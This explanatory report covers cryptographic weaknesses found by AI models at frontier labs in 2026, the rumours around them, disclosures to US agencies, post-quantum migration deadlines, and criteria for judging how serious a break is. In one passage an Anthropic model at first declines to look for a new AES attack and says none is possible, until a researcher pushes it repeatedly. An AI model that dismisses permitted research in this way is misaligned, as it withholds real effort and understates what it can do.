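# Secrecy and disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses found by AI at frontier labs

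## Background: what cryptography protects, and the events of November and December 2026

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep information secret and to prove where it came from. Most people rely on it without noticing. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), by the director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists starting a car, paying for groceries and messaging friends among the everyday acts that depend on it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break or weaken cryptographic schemes. Academics and intelligence agencies have practised it for decades, and in 2026 AI companies joined them. In November the AI company Anthropic published cryptanalytic results that its unreleased models had found. In early December US agencies confirmed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use.

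An AI company first has to decide whether to use its models to look for cryptographic weaknesses. If a model finds one, the company has to judge how serious it is, whom to tell, what to publish and when. These decisions should depend on what the weakness would let an attacker do and how quickly everyone else could replace the affected scheme.

### Hard problems and the systems that rest on them

In symmetric cryptography, the older kind, two parties use one shared secret key to encrypt and decrypt messages. This works well for people who have already met and agreed on a key, but not for a browser and a shop's server that have never communicated. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving each party a public key that anyone may see and a private key that only its owner holds.

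Such pairs are used for key exchange and digital signatures. In a key exchange (called "key establishment" in US standards), two machines agree on a shared secret even though an eavesdropper sees every message between them. In a digital signature, the holder of a private key attaches a value to a file or message that only they can produce and anyone can check with the public key. To open a secure page, a browser checks a signature to confirm that it has reached the right server, agrees on a session key with that server, and then switches to fast symmetric encryption for the page itself.

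Each scheme needs a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, which dates to 1977 (Recht, *Cryptopocalypse*, 2026), uses multiplication. A computer can multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits in far less than a second, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. The public key contains the product, and anyone who could factor it could work out the private key.

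Elliptic-curve systems instead use a rule for adding points on a certain kind of curve. The private key is a number k, and the public key is kG, the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point G. Repeated doubling makes kG quick to compute even when k has 77 digits. Finding k from kG is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and no published method for ordinary computers solves it in a feasible time on well-chosen curves. The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use numbers about 256 bits long.

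Lattice systems start from linear equations. A computer can easily solve for several hundred unknowns if it has enough equations. Adding a small random error to each equation seems to make the problem enormously harder, and cryptographers call this version learning with errors, or LWE. The problem can be described geometrically using a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a structured lattice, the coefficients follow an algebraic pattern, so a short string of numbers can represent a large table of them. This makes keys smaller, but the pattern may also help an attacker. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls asking why the standards did not accept larger keys in return for less structure, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him.

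| Underlying problem | Main systems | Jobs | Would a large quantum computer solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring large numbers | RSA | Key exchange, signatures | Yes, efficiently |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | ECDH and X25519; ECDSA and Ed25519 | Key exchange (first two), signatures (last two) | Yes, efficiently |
| Structured (module) lattices | ML-KEM; ML-DSA | Key exchange; signatures | No practical method published |

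The last column is based on a 1994 result by the mathematician Peter Shor, who showed that a quantum computer could factor integers and find discrete logarithms efficiently. No one has built a quantum computer as large as an attacker would need. Recht doubts that anyone ever will, and notes that engineers have not yet factored anything larger than 15 with one.

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains this through the question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Encryption depends on problems that are quick to check but seem slow to solve. If P equalled NP, nearly all of today's cryptography would be breakable in principle, though the proof might not provide a method fast enough to use. If P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, some checkable problems are truly hard,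 but factoring may not be one of them. Even a proof that P differs from NP would concern only the worst cases of a problem, whereas a cryptographic key is a random case, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases.

Cryptographers have no proof that these schemes are secure, only a record of failed attacks. Vought is accordingly careful, describing the new algorithms as "believed to be sufficiently secure" after a ten-year evaluation by many of the field's leading researchers. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption "shaky". That seems harsh for factoring, which has withstood nearly fifty years of scrutiny as the basis of RSA, but less so for structured lattices, where the first US standards date from 2024. A record of failed attacks is only as informative as the effort behind them. If AI models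 can do decades' worth of mathematical work in a few weeks, a scheme's long survival against human analysts is weaker evidence of its security than it used to be.

### Security levels, and breaks that exist only on paper

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme by its security level, expressed in bits. A level of n bits means an attacker needs about 2^n operations to break the scheme, so each extra bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, the attacker needs about 3.4 × 10^38 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second about 11 trillion years.

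The security level usually differs from the length of the key. The best published general attack on an elliptic curve takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, so designers count a 256-bit curve as 128 bits of security. Factoring is easier for a given key length, so an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to reach the same level. Valsorda (2026) notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the US rules for national security systems set a uniform target of 256 bits of security and therefore require the largest versions of the new lattice schemes, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87.

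A break is any method that defeats a scheme with less work than its designers claimed, so a break can be good mathematics and still harm nobody. If a new method cut a scheme from 128 bits to 100, an attack would be about 270 million times faster than the designers claimed, but the machine above would still need some 40,000 years. At 80 bits, it would need two weeks. News that a scheme has been "broken" is therefore hard to act on unless you know how much work the attack takes.

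Some results give no useful number because they are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the work grows as keys get longer. Such a result can be true and still be of no use to an attacker. In an invented example, the old attack on a scheme with key size n takes 2^(n/8) operations, and a newly discovered one takes 2^(10(log₂ n)²). The new attack is far faster for very large n, but at n = 1,024 it takes 2^1000 operations and the old one takes 2^128. The new attack becomes faster only somewhere past n = 15,000, where both need more than 2^1900 operations. If every deployed key has n = 1,024, the discovery doesn't change what an attacker can do this year.

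The main result in Anthropic's lattice papers is of this type. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who advise on disclosing breaks, wrote in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It also needs a large quantum computer.

Asymptotic results still matter because they can be early signs of practical ones. Aaronson points out that researchers very often improve the constants that make an algorithm impractical, and CIRG expects improvements to this attack in the near future. It is not yet known whether those improvements will reduce the computation needed to break keys of the size people use. An asymptotic break is a reason to watch a scheme and have an alternative ready, whereas a practical break calls for replacing the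 scheme quickly.

### Old traffic and new forgeries

The damage from a practical break depends on which of the two jobs the scheme was doing.

A broken key exchange exposes connections recorded before the break. An eavesdropper who recorded a connection in 2026 has the encrypted data and the public values that the two machines exchanged to agree on a key. If a method for solving the underlying problem appears in 2033, the eavesdropper can compute the session key from the recording and read everything. This strategy is called "harvest now, decrypt later". President Trump cited it as a reason for action in the White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

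Replacing the scheme protects only traffic sent afterward. A medical record that was sent over the network in 2026 and must stay private until 2050 remains exposed to any break before 2050, even if the hospital replaces the scheme in 2030. The deadline for changing a key exchange is therefore the expected date of the break minus the number of years the data must stay secret. For long-lived secrets, that deadline may already have passed.

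Signatures fail in the other direction. A break in 2033 does not undo a software update that a phone verified and installed in 2026. From 2033 on, though, the attacker can sign malicious updates in the manufacturer's name, impersonate a bank's website, or spend somebody else's cryptocurrency. An organisation that has fully replaced its signature scheme by then loses little. (It does lose some evidence, since a forger can put an old date on a new document, and a bare signature from the old scheme no longer settles which contracts are real.)

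Most migration plans put key exchange first because of this difference. The difference can also make people too confident about signatures, which take longer to replace. Two machines that support a new key exchange benefit as soon as they use it. A new signature scheme gives no protection while devices still accept the old one, because a forger will use the old one. Valsorda makes this point about the root keys on which trust in certificates depends, saying that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable root key remains. Some devices carry such a key in hardware, and their owners may have to replace the device.

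### Post-quantum migration and its deadlines

Migration means replacing one cryptographic scheme with another across deployed systems. The current migration is a response to Shor's result. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. ML-KEM, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, for signatures, are both based on structured lattices. SLH-DSA, another signature scheme, is slower and produces larger signatures, but it is based on hash functions, so it could serve as a fallback if lattice-based signatures were broken.

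Several US deadlines now apply, set by different documents for different systems. The executive order covers federal information or systems that the government has designated "high value assets", as well as "high impact systems", those with the top federal rating for the harm a compromise could do. It excludes national security systems, which come under the NSA's own rules, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the next deadline under those rules.

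| Date | Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms | NSA rules, as reported by Otto |
| 2 January 2030 | Federal agencies must support version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections | Vought's memorandum, following an earlier order |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems must use post-quantum key exchange | Executive order of June 2026 |
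| 31 December 2031 | The same systems must use post-quantum signatures | Executive order of June 2026 |
| 2035 | Agencies should finish migrating their remaining systems | Vought's memorandum |

Press accounts disagree about the last deadline. Otto wrote that the June order had moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that the order gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The 2035 date comes from the memorandum that Vought issued two days after the order and does not appear in the order itself. It is less strict than the other deadlines because agencies may consider risk and what vendors have on sale. The order sets no general deadline for private companies, but it directs the procurement regulators to propose a rule that would require certain federal contractors to meet the NIST standards by the end of 2030. Some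 companies have set earlier deadlines for themselves; Google's is 2029.

Vought's memorandum also describes two precautions in case the new schemes fail too. A hybrid runs an old scheme and a new one together, such as an elliptic-curve key exchange and ML-KEM, and derives the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. Cryptographic agility means building systems so that administrators can change the algorithm through a configuration file, without rewriting the software. Vought recommends agility everywhere but calls hybrids a resource-intensive stopgap.

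This timetable is based on the threat from quantum computers. Vought writes that none capable of breaking today's cryptography is yet known to exist and that one may arrive in the coming decade, which makes 2030 and 2035 look like reasonable targets. A mathematical shortcut that ran on ordinary computers would need no new hardware, so it could be found at any time. The people who learned of it first would know, before those planning the migration did, that less time might remain.

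### Chronology, 25 November to 3 December 2026

- **25 November:** Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes of being "virtually certain" that AI labs are sitting on "one or more bombshells" in cryptanalysis.
- **28 November:** As speculation spreads, the forecaster Peter Wildeford tweets that the matter is "still an 'if'", according to the timeline of Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.
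- **29 November:** Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports the appearance of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose website lists 21 members.
- **30 November:** Anthropic publishes its lattice papers, and CIRG publishes its assessment of them.
- **2 December:** Three US bodies (the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency) issue a joint statement on AI advances in cryptography, and the NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum schemes.
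- **Night of 2 to 3 December:** Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urge organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible", in a statement quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.
- **3 December:** Google and Mozilla, the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announce a migration away from P-256, according to Mowshowitz.

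## Judging from outside whether a lab is holding back a result

In the last week of November 2026, hardly anyone outside the AI companies could check whether one of them was holding back a cryptographic result. The public had a blog post, a radio interview and many retellings of both. By 5 December, US agencies, the companies and newspapers had published enough information for an outsider to review the rumours one at a time.

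### The "everyone is keeping quiet" remark

The phrase comes from *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (roughly "The breakthroughs and the dramatic fear", 2026), a Hebrew report by the Israeli news site ynet. The report relayed a Guardian article published the same morning, Saturday 28 November, so the English phrase is translated back from ynet's Hebrew translation. ynet credited the remark to "a leading mathematician", who thought the silence might be due to the enormous implications.

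The speaker was almost certainly the British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy. *AI LABS REPORTEDLY SITTING ON “BOMBSHELL” REVELATIONS THAT COULD CAUSE GLOBAL CHAOS* (Uniting Now, 2026) summarised the same Guardian article and named du Sautoy among its experts. *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (The News International, 2026) quotes him in English. Du Sautoy complained that nobody was discussing the problem "at the heart of protecting all our electronic secrets", and added, "Some of us are thinking: maybe they've already solved it". He said the implications would be so massive "that everyone has just kept it quiet". *Ai Labs Bombshell* (Cole, 2026) places the interview on BBC Radio 4's Today programme on Friday 27 November.

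Du Sautoy was openly guessing. He began with "we don't know" and cited no source inside a lab. He argued that AI had solved many famous problems but nobody was talking about this one, so the silence might mean something.

None of these reports attributes the remark to Aaronson, but a hurried reader could easily think they do, since they all also discuss his "bombshells". The reports are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because outlets in several countries ran the same few quotations on the same day. Some outlets changed the meaning. For example, according to the summary line above Cole's article, Aaronson said that breakthroughs "may be months away", but he had written that the labs already had them.

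### What Aaronson claimed

In a post of 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs were "now sitting on one or more bombshells". He was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and said he would remain so until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab. He named no company or scheme in the passages that newspapers quoted.

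According to Mowshowitz, Aaronson predicted that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". By 30 November he was more careful, writing that he had "no specific information" about whether the labs were sitting on imminent dangers to current encryption, only a huge number of rumours that he could neither dismiss nor trace to their origin. He compared the situation to hearing meows from a bag. He was almost certain that it held a cat, but other people had told him that it also held venomous snakes and live Ebola, and he didn't know how far to believe them.

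Mowshowitz, linking to a post by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, writes that much of the early talk looks in hindsight like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. That seems right about anyone who took Aaronson's post as news that encryption had already failed. But Aaronson's wording made the mistake easy. A newspaper reader who learns that secret algorithms will break deployed systems has no reason to think, as a cryptographer would, that the "break" may exist only on paper. Mowshowitz concedes that one can see why the post caused some panic.

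### How much each sign was worth

A sign is evidence that a lab is withholding a result only if the sign is more likely to appear when the lab is withholding one than when it has none. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the updated odds.

In an example with invented figures, an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that a lab is holding back a result. If a lab with a secret result would stay silent 98% of the time and a lab with nothing would stay silent 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.09, and silence raises the estimate from 50% to 52%. If a well-connected expert would write a post like Aaronson's in 60% of the cases where labs hold something and 10% of the cases where they don't, the ratio is 6, and the post raises the estimate from 50% to 86%. Newspaper reports that repeat the post add no further evidence,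 because newspapers would repeat it in either case.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but silence, the sign du Sautoy relied on, is surely one of the weakest. A company that has found nothing still has a reason not to comment, because once it starts denying false rumours, its refusal to deny another one looks like a confession. Silence also doesn't mean that a result is dangerous. Anthropic waited until 30 November to publish a lattice result that threatened nobody's data, and Aaronson wrote that he didn't understand why it had not simply released the paper when the rumours began.

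Labs sometimes deny rumours. According to Mowshowitz, Martin Shkreli trolled the internet on 4 December by claiming that someone had proved P = BQP, and OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied it. If P = BQP, ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Chen's denial doesn't rule out an efficient factoring method for ordinary computers, which could exist even if P and BQP differ. Because OpenAI answered this rumour, its silence on the others is slightly more informative.

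The absence of cryptography from OpenAI's October release is a more interesting sign. On 6 October the company published a large batch of AI-written mathematics, which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, put at 372 results. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, observed that cryptography was "conspicuous by its absence". The batch included number theory, a faster way to multiply integers and a lot of complexity theory, all closely related to cryptanalysis. Birch also relayed a claim in Aaronson's post, attributed to sources, that the big AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

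OpenAI may have left out cryptanalytic results, but it may equally have given the model no such problems, or the model may have tried them and failed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. If ten of the 4,000 were cryptanalytic and no harder than the rest, the chance of no success on any of them would be about 38%, and the absence of cryptanalytic results would mean very little. With forty such problems, the chance falls to 2%, and the absence would be hard to explain unless OpenAI deliberately left results out or the problems were unusually hard. OpenAI has not said how many there were, if any. The absence is a good reason to ask the company whether it withheld results, but a poor basis for assuming the answer.

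The pace of the other results shows what the models can do. The manuscripts that Aaronson linked to are dated between 23 September and 5 October, and he thought that almost any of the results he listed could have been the result of the year in its area. Some confirmed what specialists already believed, such as L = BPL, which says that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. Others went against expectation, such as the solution to a problem Aaronson had helped to pose about building quantum operations. Because the models have produced such unexpected results, cryptographers' belief that factoring is hard is less reassuring than it was. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told reporters that it is "no longer clear where the limit is".

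Even a model that is very good at mathematics can't find a fast factoring method if none exists. And a result can astonish theorists without changing anything in practice. OpenAI's multiplication algorithm broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. In all earlier methods, the number of steps grew at least as fast as n log n, where n is the length of the numbers. The new method replaces log n with log n raised to a power that Aaronson gives as roughly 0.9999999999999. For numbers a billion digits long, that change alone saves less than one part in a trillion. A complexity theorist could still reasonably call a result of this kind a "bombshell."

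Anthropic's result on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, was a better guide to what the models could do in cryptanalysis. In July, Birch notes, Anthropic reported that its model had cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This means a lab had found and published a serious weakness in a cryptographic scheme months before the rumours began. But nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so we can infer little from Anthropic's openness about how it would handle a weakness in something people use.

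Aaronson's anonymous sources were the strongest sign available in November. He specialises in the relevant mathematics, put his name to the claim, and separated what he was sure of from what he wasn't. He also faced a backlash, with critics accusing him of spreading irresponsible rumours and one demanding that his university fire him.

The weakness of such testimony is that several sources may be repeating the same piece of news. Aaronson describes Charles Hoskinson, who leaked an encoded version of the lattice paper's title on 29 November, as one of "many" cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed. With so many people briefed, word was likely to get out and to lose detail as it spread. The News International wrote of researchers who had heard that labs could break public-key cryptography in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the key length. Two days later,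 Anthropic published a *quasi*-polynomial method, whose work grows somewhat faster than that, for a *quantum* computer, against *structured lattices*. Without those qualifiers, the result matches the rumour. Nobody has shown that the rumour started this way, but an outsider should expect anonymous sources to be much more reliable about whether a result exists than about what it is.

### Reasons for doubt

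Some of the scepticism in November was weak. One of Aaronson's critics, an investor in the quantum-computing company D-Wave, insisted that only a quantum computer could threaten cryptography, but nobody has proved this. The News International presented Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as rejecting the possibility of a break, but he actually said that discoveries were unlikely to undo encryption "by the end of the week". That could be true even if a lab were holding a very serious result.

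Cook (2026), a consulting mathematician, suspected in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that the labs were not withholding encryption breakthroughs, and asked which cryptographic building blocks AI results are more or less likely to weaken. Most of the press coverage did not address that question and treated encryption as a single thing that is either secure or broken, even though a method that breaks one family of schemes may not affect another.

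A member of CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, called the rumours "exaggerated or outright false". This deserves more weight than most of the commentary, because Anthropic had shown the group its lattice drafts and members could compare the rumours with them. But an exaggerated rumour is partly true, and an outsider cannot tell from the remark which rumours were exaggerated and which were false. Also, any member who had agreed to an embargo on another finding could not have confirmed that finding.

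Anthropic's announcement on 30 November seemed to prove the sceptics right. The company said that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and that it had tried and failed to extend the main method into a practical threat. For about two days, the most natural reading was that the lattice result was the secret Aaronson had alluded to, and that Anthropic was holding nothing else back. One small hint to the contrary was Anthropic's statement that it was publishing "the most impactful" full papers, which implies that it had others, though presumably lesser ones.

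### The rumours after the December disclosures

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Parekh, said the private disclosures behind the official warning of 2 December concerned "previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems". According to Mowshowitz, the Financial Times then reported that unpublished work by both OpenAI and Anthropic, distinct from the lattice papers, had prompted the warning.

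The names of the two companies come from the Financial Times. Mowshowitz also links to a briefing in The Information, but it summarizes another outlet's reporting, so it isn't a second source. The story's other claim, that the findings were not the lattice papers, is easier to believe on public evidence alone. The lattice papers lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum schemes. The NSA was urging everyone to move to post-quantum schemes immediately, and it would be strange to give that advice because of a result that counts, if only slightly, against the schemes it recommends.

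| Rumour in late November | What had become public by 5 December | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labs are withholding cryptographic results from the public | The agencies confirmed private disclosures; the Financial Times attributed unpublished findings to OpenAI and Anthropic | Supported |
| Some of the results affect systems in use | The agencies confirmed this without naming a system | Supported, but severity unknown |
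| AI has broken RSA | The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat | Unsupported, and unlikely for any practical break |
| A lab has a fast factoring algorithm | No agency or company has announced one | Unsupported |
| Labs are hiding their findings from government | The companies made their disclosures to the US government | Contradicted, though the timing is unclear |

Aaronson's confident claim has held up well. More than one lab had unpublished cryptographic results when he wrote, if the Financial Times report is right and the findings it describes predate his post. Even without that report, he was right about Anthropic, which already had a lattice result. His forecast about deployed systems is harder to judge, because a discovery can affect a system by lowering its security level by a few bits, which few newspaper readers would call breaking it. Cook's suspicion looks weaker than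 it did in November, at least if "breakthroughs" includes any serious unpublished weakness.

On 1 December, Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* described the claim that AI had "cracked" encryption as a rumour circulating on social media. Mowshowitz, who takes the official warnings very seriously, writes that to the best of his understanding it is untrue. The agencies' statement that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat also counts against the claim, because the ability to forge or decrypt at will wherever RSA is in use would be such a threat.

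The agencies' assurance does not rule out a factoring algorithm that theorists would call fast, meaning one that runs in polynomial time. An algorithm that took n^20 steps, where n is the key length in bits, would meet that definition and be a major theoretical result. But it would need about 2^232 operations to break a 3,072-bit RSA key, while published methods need about 2^128. Nothing public suggests that the agencies know of such an algorithm, but if they did, they could still truthfully say that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

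Uniting Now had complained on 28 November that private companies were deciding alone what dangerous mathematics to keep secret, leaving governments "scrambling to catch up". At least by December, the claim about governments was wrong for the United States. Anthropic had given the US government a draft of its lattice results, and the agencies' statement acknowledged the other disclosures. The public record does not show how long the companies waited before making those other disclosures, or whether they told any other government.

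### Google

Much less is known about Google than about OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the Financial Times attributed the findings to those two companies and did not mention Google. Publicly, Google has so far only signed the joint industry statement and, with Mozilla, planned to drop the P-256 curve.

Google may have made its P-256 announcement because of a finding of its own, because it learned of someone else's in confidence, or because of the NSA's public warning alone. Its conduct so far would look much the same in each case. Google has a browser and a cloud service as well as an AI lab, so it would have reason to act on the warning even if its own models had found nothing. Mozilla, which has no frontier lab, made the same move, and Cloudflare and Oracle, which are not known for frontier models, also signed the joint statement.

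## Deciding whether to search for weaknesses, and grading what is found

An AI company can avoid most decisions about disclosure by never looking for cryptographic weaknesses. OpenAI seemed to have chosen this course by 30 November 2026. That day, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. Anthropic, by contrast, had been publishing its models' attacks on cryptographic schemes since July.

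The contrast ended five days later, on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies also defended searching for such weaknesses. Chen's instruction therefore looks more like a rule about who at OpenAI may search than a decision to stop searching.

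### OpenAI's instruction

Chen told employees to "tread carefully" because a breakthrough involving encryption could "melt the internet", according to passages of the article reproduced in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a post on a security blog. He warned against research in fields including factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true). The warning also covered models that only OpenAI's employees can use.

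Chen thought a cryptographic break could do more damage than PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that underpins an estimated 70% of the web. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found those flaws with an OpenAI model, and that some organisations took their sites offline as attempts to exploit them surged. PHP's developers could release a patch, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme would force everyone who uses the scheme to replace it.

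Stephanie Palazzolo, one of the reporters who broke the story, clarified that OpenAI was not halting its cryptographic work entirely. Employees could no longer ask the models about cryptography or use them for their own exploratory work in the field, and the company reportedly moved its remaining work to a "need to know" basis. The public knows of the instruction only through journalists, because OpenAI declined to comment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*).

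The list of fields is very broad, and banning work in all of them would stop a lot of harmless research. Mathematicians study factoring for its own sake, for example, and engineers use Boolean satisfiability programs to check chip designs. Under a narrower ban, a researcher could still find a weakness by accident while working on a related problem, so even a lab that has decided not to search for weaknesses needs a plan for handling one.

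### The case for not searching

One reason not to search for weaknesses is that the results could leak. A lab that finds a weakness may have to protect it for years, until the rest of the world has replaced the affected scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They did not say how many people can see the findings or how they think someone might steal them.

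The security of the models probably matters as much as the security of the findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding its attack on the signature scheme HAWK cost about $100,000 and took 60 hours of work. A thief who copied a model with that ability, and knew roughly where to look, might be able to find the attack without the paper. The model's working records would also be worth stealing if the result were dangerous, because they can reveal how an attack works. Anthropic chose to publish the reasoning its model wrote while inventing an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and that document contains the attack's central idea.

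Some critics think the labs should never have searched for weaknesses. Lovelace, writing on Substack, complains that none of the companies paused to ask "Should we be doing this?" and that everyone else now has to deal with the consequences. The second complaint seems fair, since banks and hospitals will pay for a faster migration that they did not plan. But the companies say the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so someone else could have found them if the labs had not looked.

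### The case for searching

OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models on cryptography to learn what a model can do before they release it and to give defenders time to act.

Without such tests, a company might learn from its customers that a model it already sells to the public can break a cryptographic scheme. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would struggle to judge whether those safeguards work without knowing what the models can do with them off.

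Giving defenders time is valuable only if someone else might find the same weakness. The companies note that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, for the argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI has also released models that anyone can download and run, and it can't control whether an outsider who finds a weakness with one of them reports it privately or posts it online.

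Another argument for searching is timing. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced in July, wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already replacing its public-key schemes. A weakness found now can still change which schemes people adopt. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem that public-key cryptography could use, since there would then be nothing to migrate to.

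A search is informative only if the model makes a serious attempt. When Anthropic first pointed its model at AES, the model did not try to find an attack and responded that nobody could improve on the existing ones. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new before it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one on a weakened version of AES. If the researcher had stopped after the first run, Anthropic might have counted the model's failure as evidence that AES had no such weakness.

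Anthropic has since broadened its search. By the end of July it had attacks of varying strength on several other ciphers and hash functions. It had also built CryptanalysisBench with three universities, a set of tests that others can use to measure how well a model does cryptanalysis. The company wrote that it would be prudent to consider what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world impact, and that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. It kept searching while that question was open. About four months later it acknowledged findings about cryptography in use, but said none of them immediately threatens the public.

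Whether searching is safer than not searching depends mostly on how likely the result is to leak and how much a warning would speed up the scheme's replacement. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 30% chance of finding a weakness before everyone has replaced the scheme. If a lab finds it first, its warning speeds up the replacement and cuts that chance to 15%, but there is a 10% chance that the result leaks from the lab. The total risk that attackers learn of the weakness in time to use it is then about 24%, so searching helps. With a 25% chance of a leak, the total is about 36%, which is worse than not searching. In this example, searching reduces the risk only if the chance of a leak is below about 18%.

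The balance also depends on the scheme. If nobody has deployed it, a leak does almost no harm, and the case for searching is overwhelming. If a scheme is widely used and has no replacement, a warning barely reduces the 30%, and almost any risk of a leak is enough reason not to search. RSA and elliptic curves are widely used but have replacements, so a search by a small, well-guarded team is defensible. Both companies appear to have arrived at roughly this arrangement.

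### Six questions for grading a result

Once a lab has a result, it has to decide how serious the result is. It can mostly do this by answering six questions, which an outsider can ask too.

**Is the scheme deployed?** This question applies to the exact version attacked. AES is widely deployed, but Anthropic's attack works on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling, and the full cipher has 10 when used with 128-bit keys. Cryptographers study such reduced versions to estimate the full cipher's security margin.

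**Does the result hold at real key sizes?** Anthropic's lattice papers don't meet this test for now, because their main method becomes competitive only at sizes that nobody uses. A result can also hold at every size but be practical only at the smallest, as with HAWK.

**What does the attack require?** Whether an attack is practical depends on how many messages it needs as well as how many operations. The AES attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, or about 4 × 10^31, which makes it impractical however fast the rest of it runs. Anthropic's model also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on those 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages.

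int08h raises a related point, which is what an attacker needs besides the public key. Some attacks require many signatures from one device, so the attacker must first get access to it. Others rely on a huge table that the attacker computes once and then uses against every key. An attack that costs $100 million per key threatens a few very valuable secrets, whereas one that costs $100 million once and $100 per key after that threatens nearly everyone. The word "broken" conveys none of this. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's report in December that the P-256 curve "was broken", he added that he didn't know the details "(and they matter)".

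**Is a replacement ready?** Replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are ready, and OpenAI and Anthropic say the new standards do not share the weaknesses they found. The two companies have moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A serious flaw in structured lattices would be harder to deal with, so CIRG wants standards bodies to prioritise public-key systems with more diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

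**Can an attacker read past traffic?** This is possible if the scheme handles key exchange and someone recorded the connection. For signature schemes, the danger is future forgeries.

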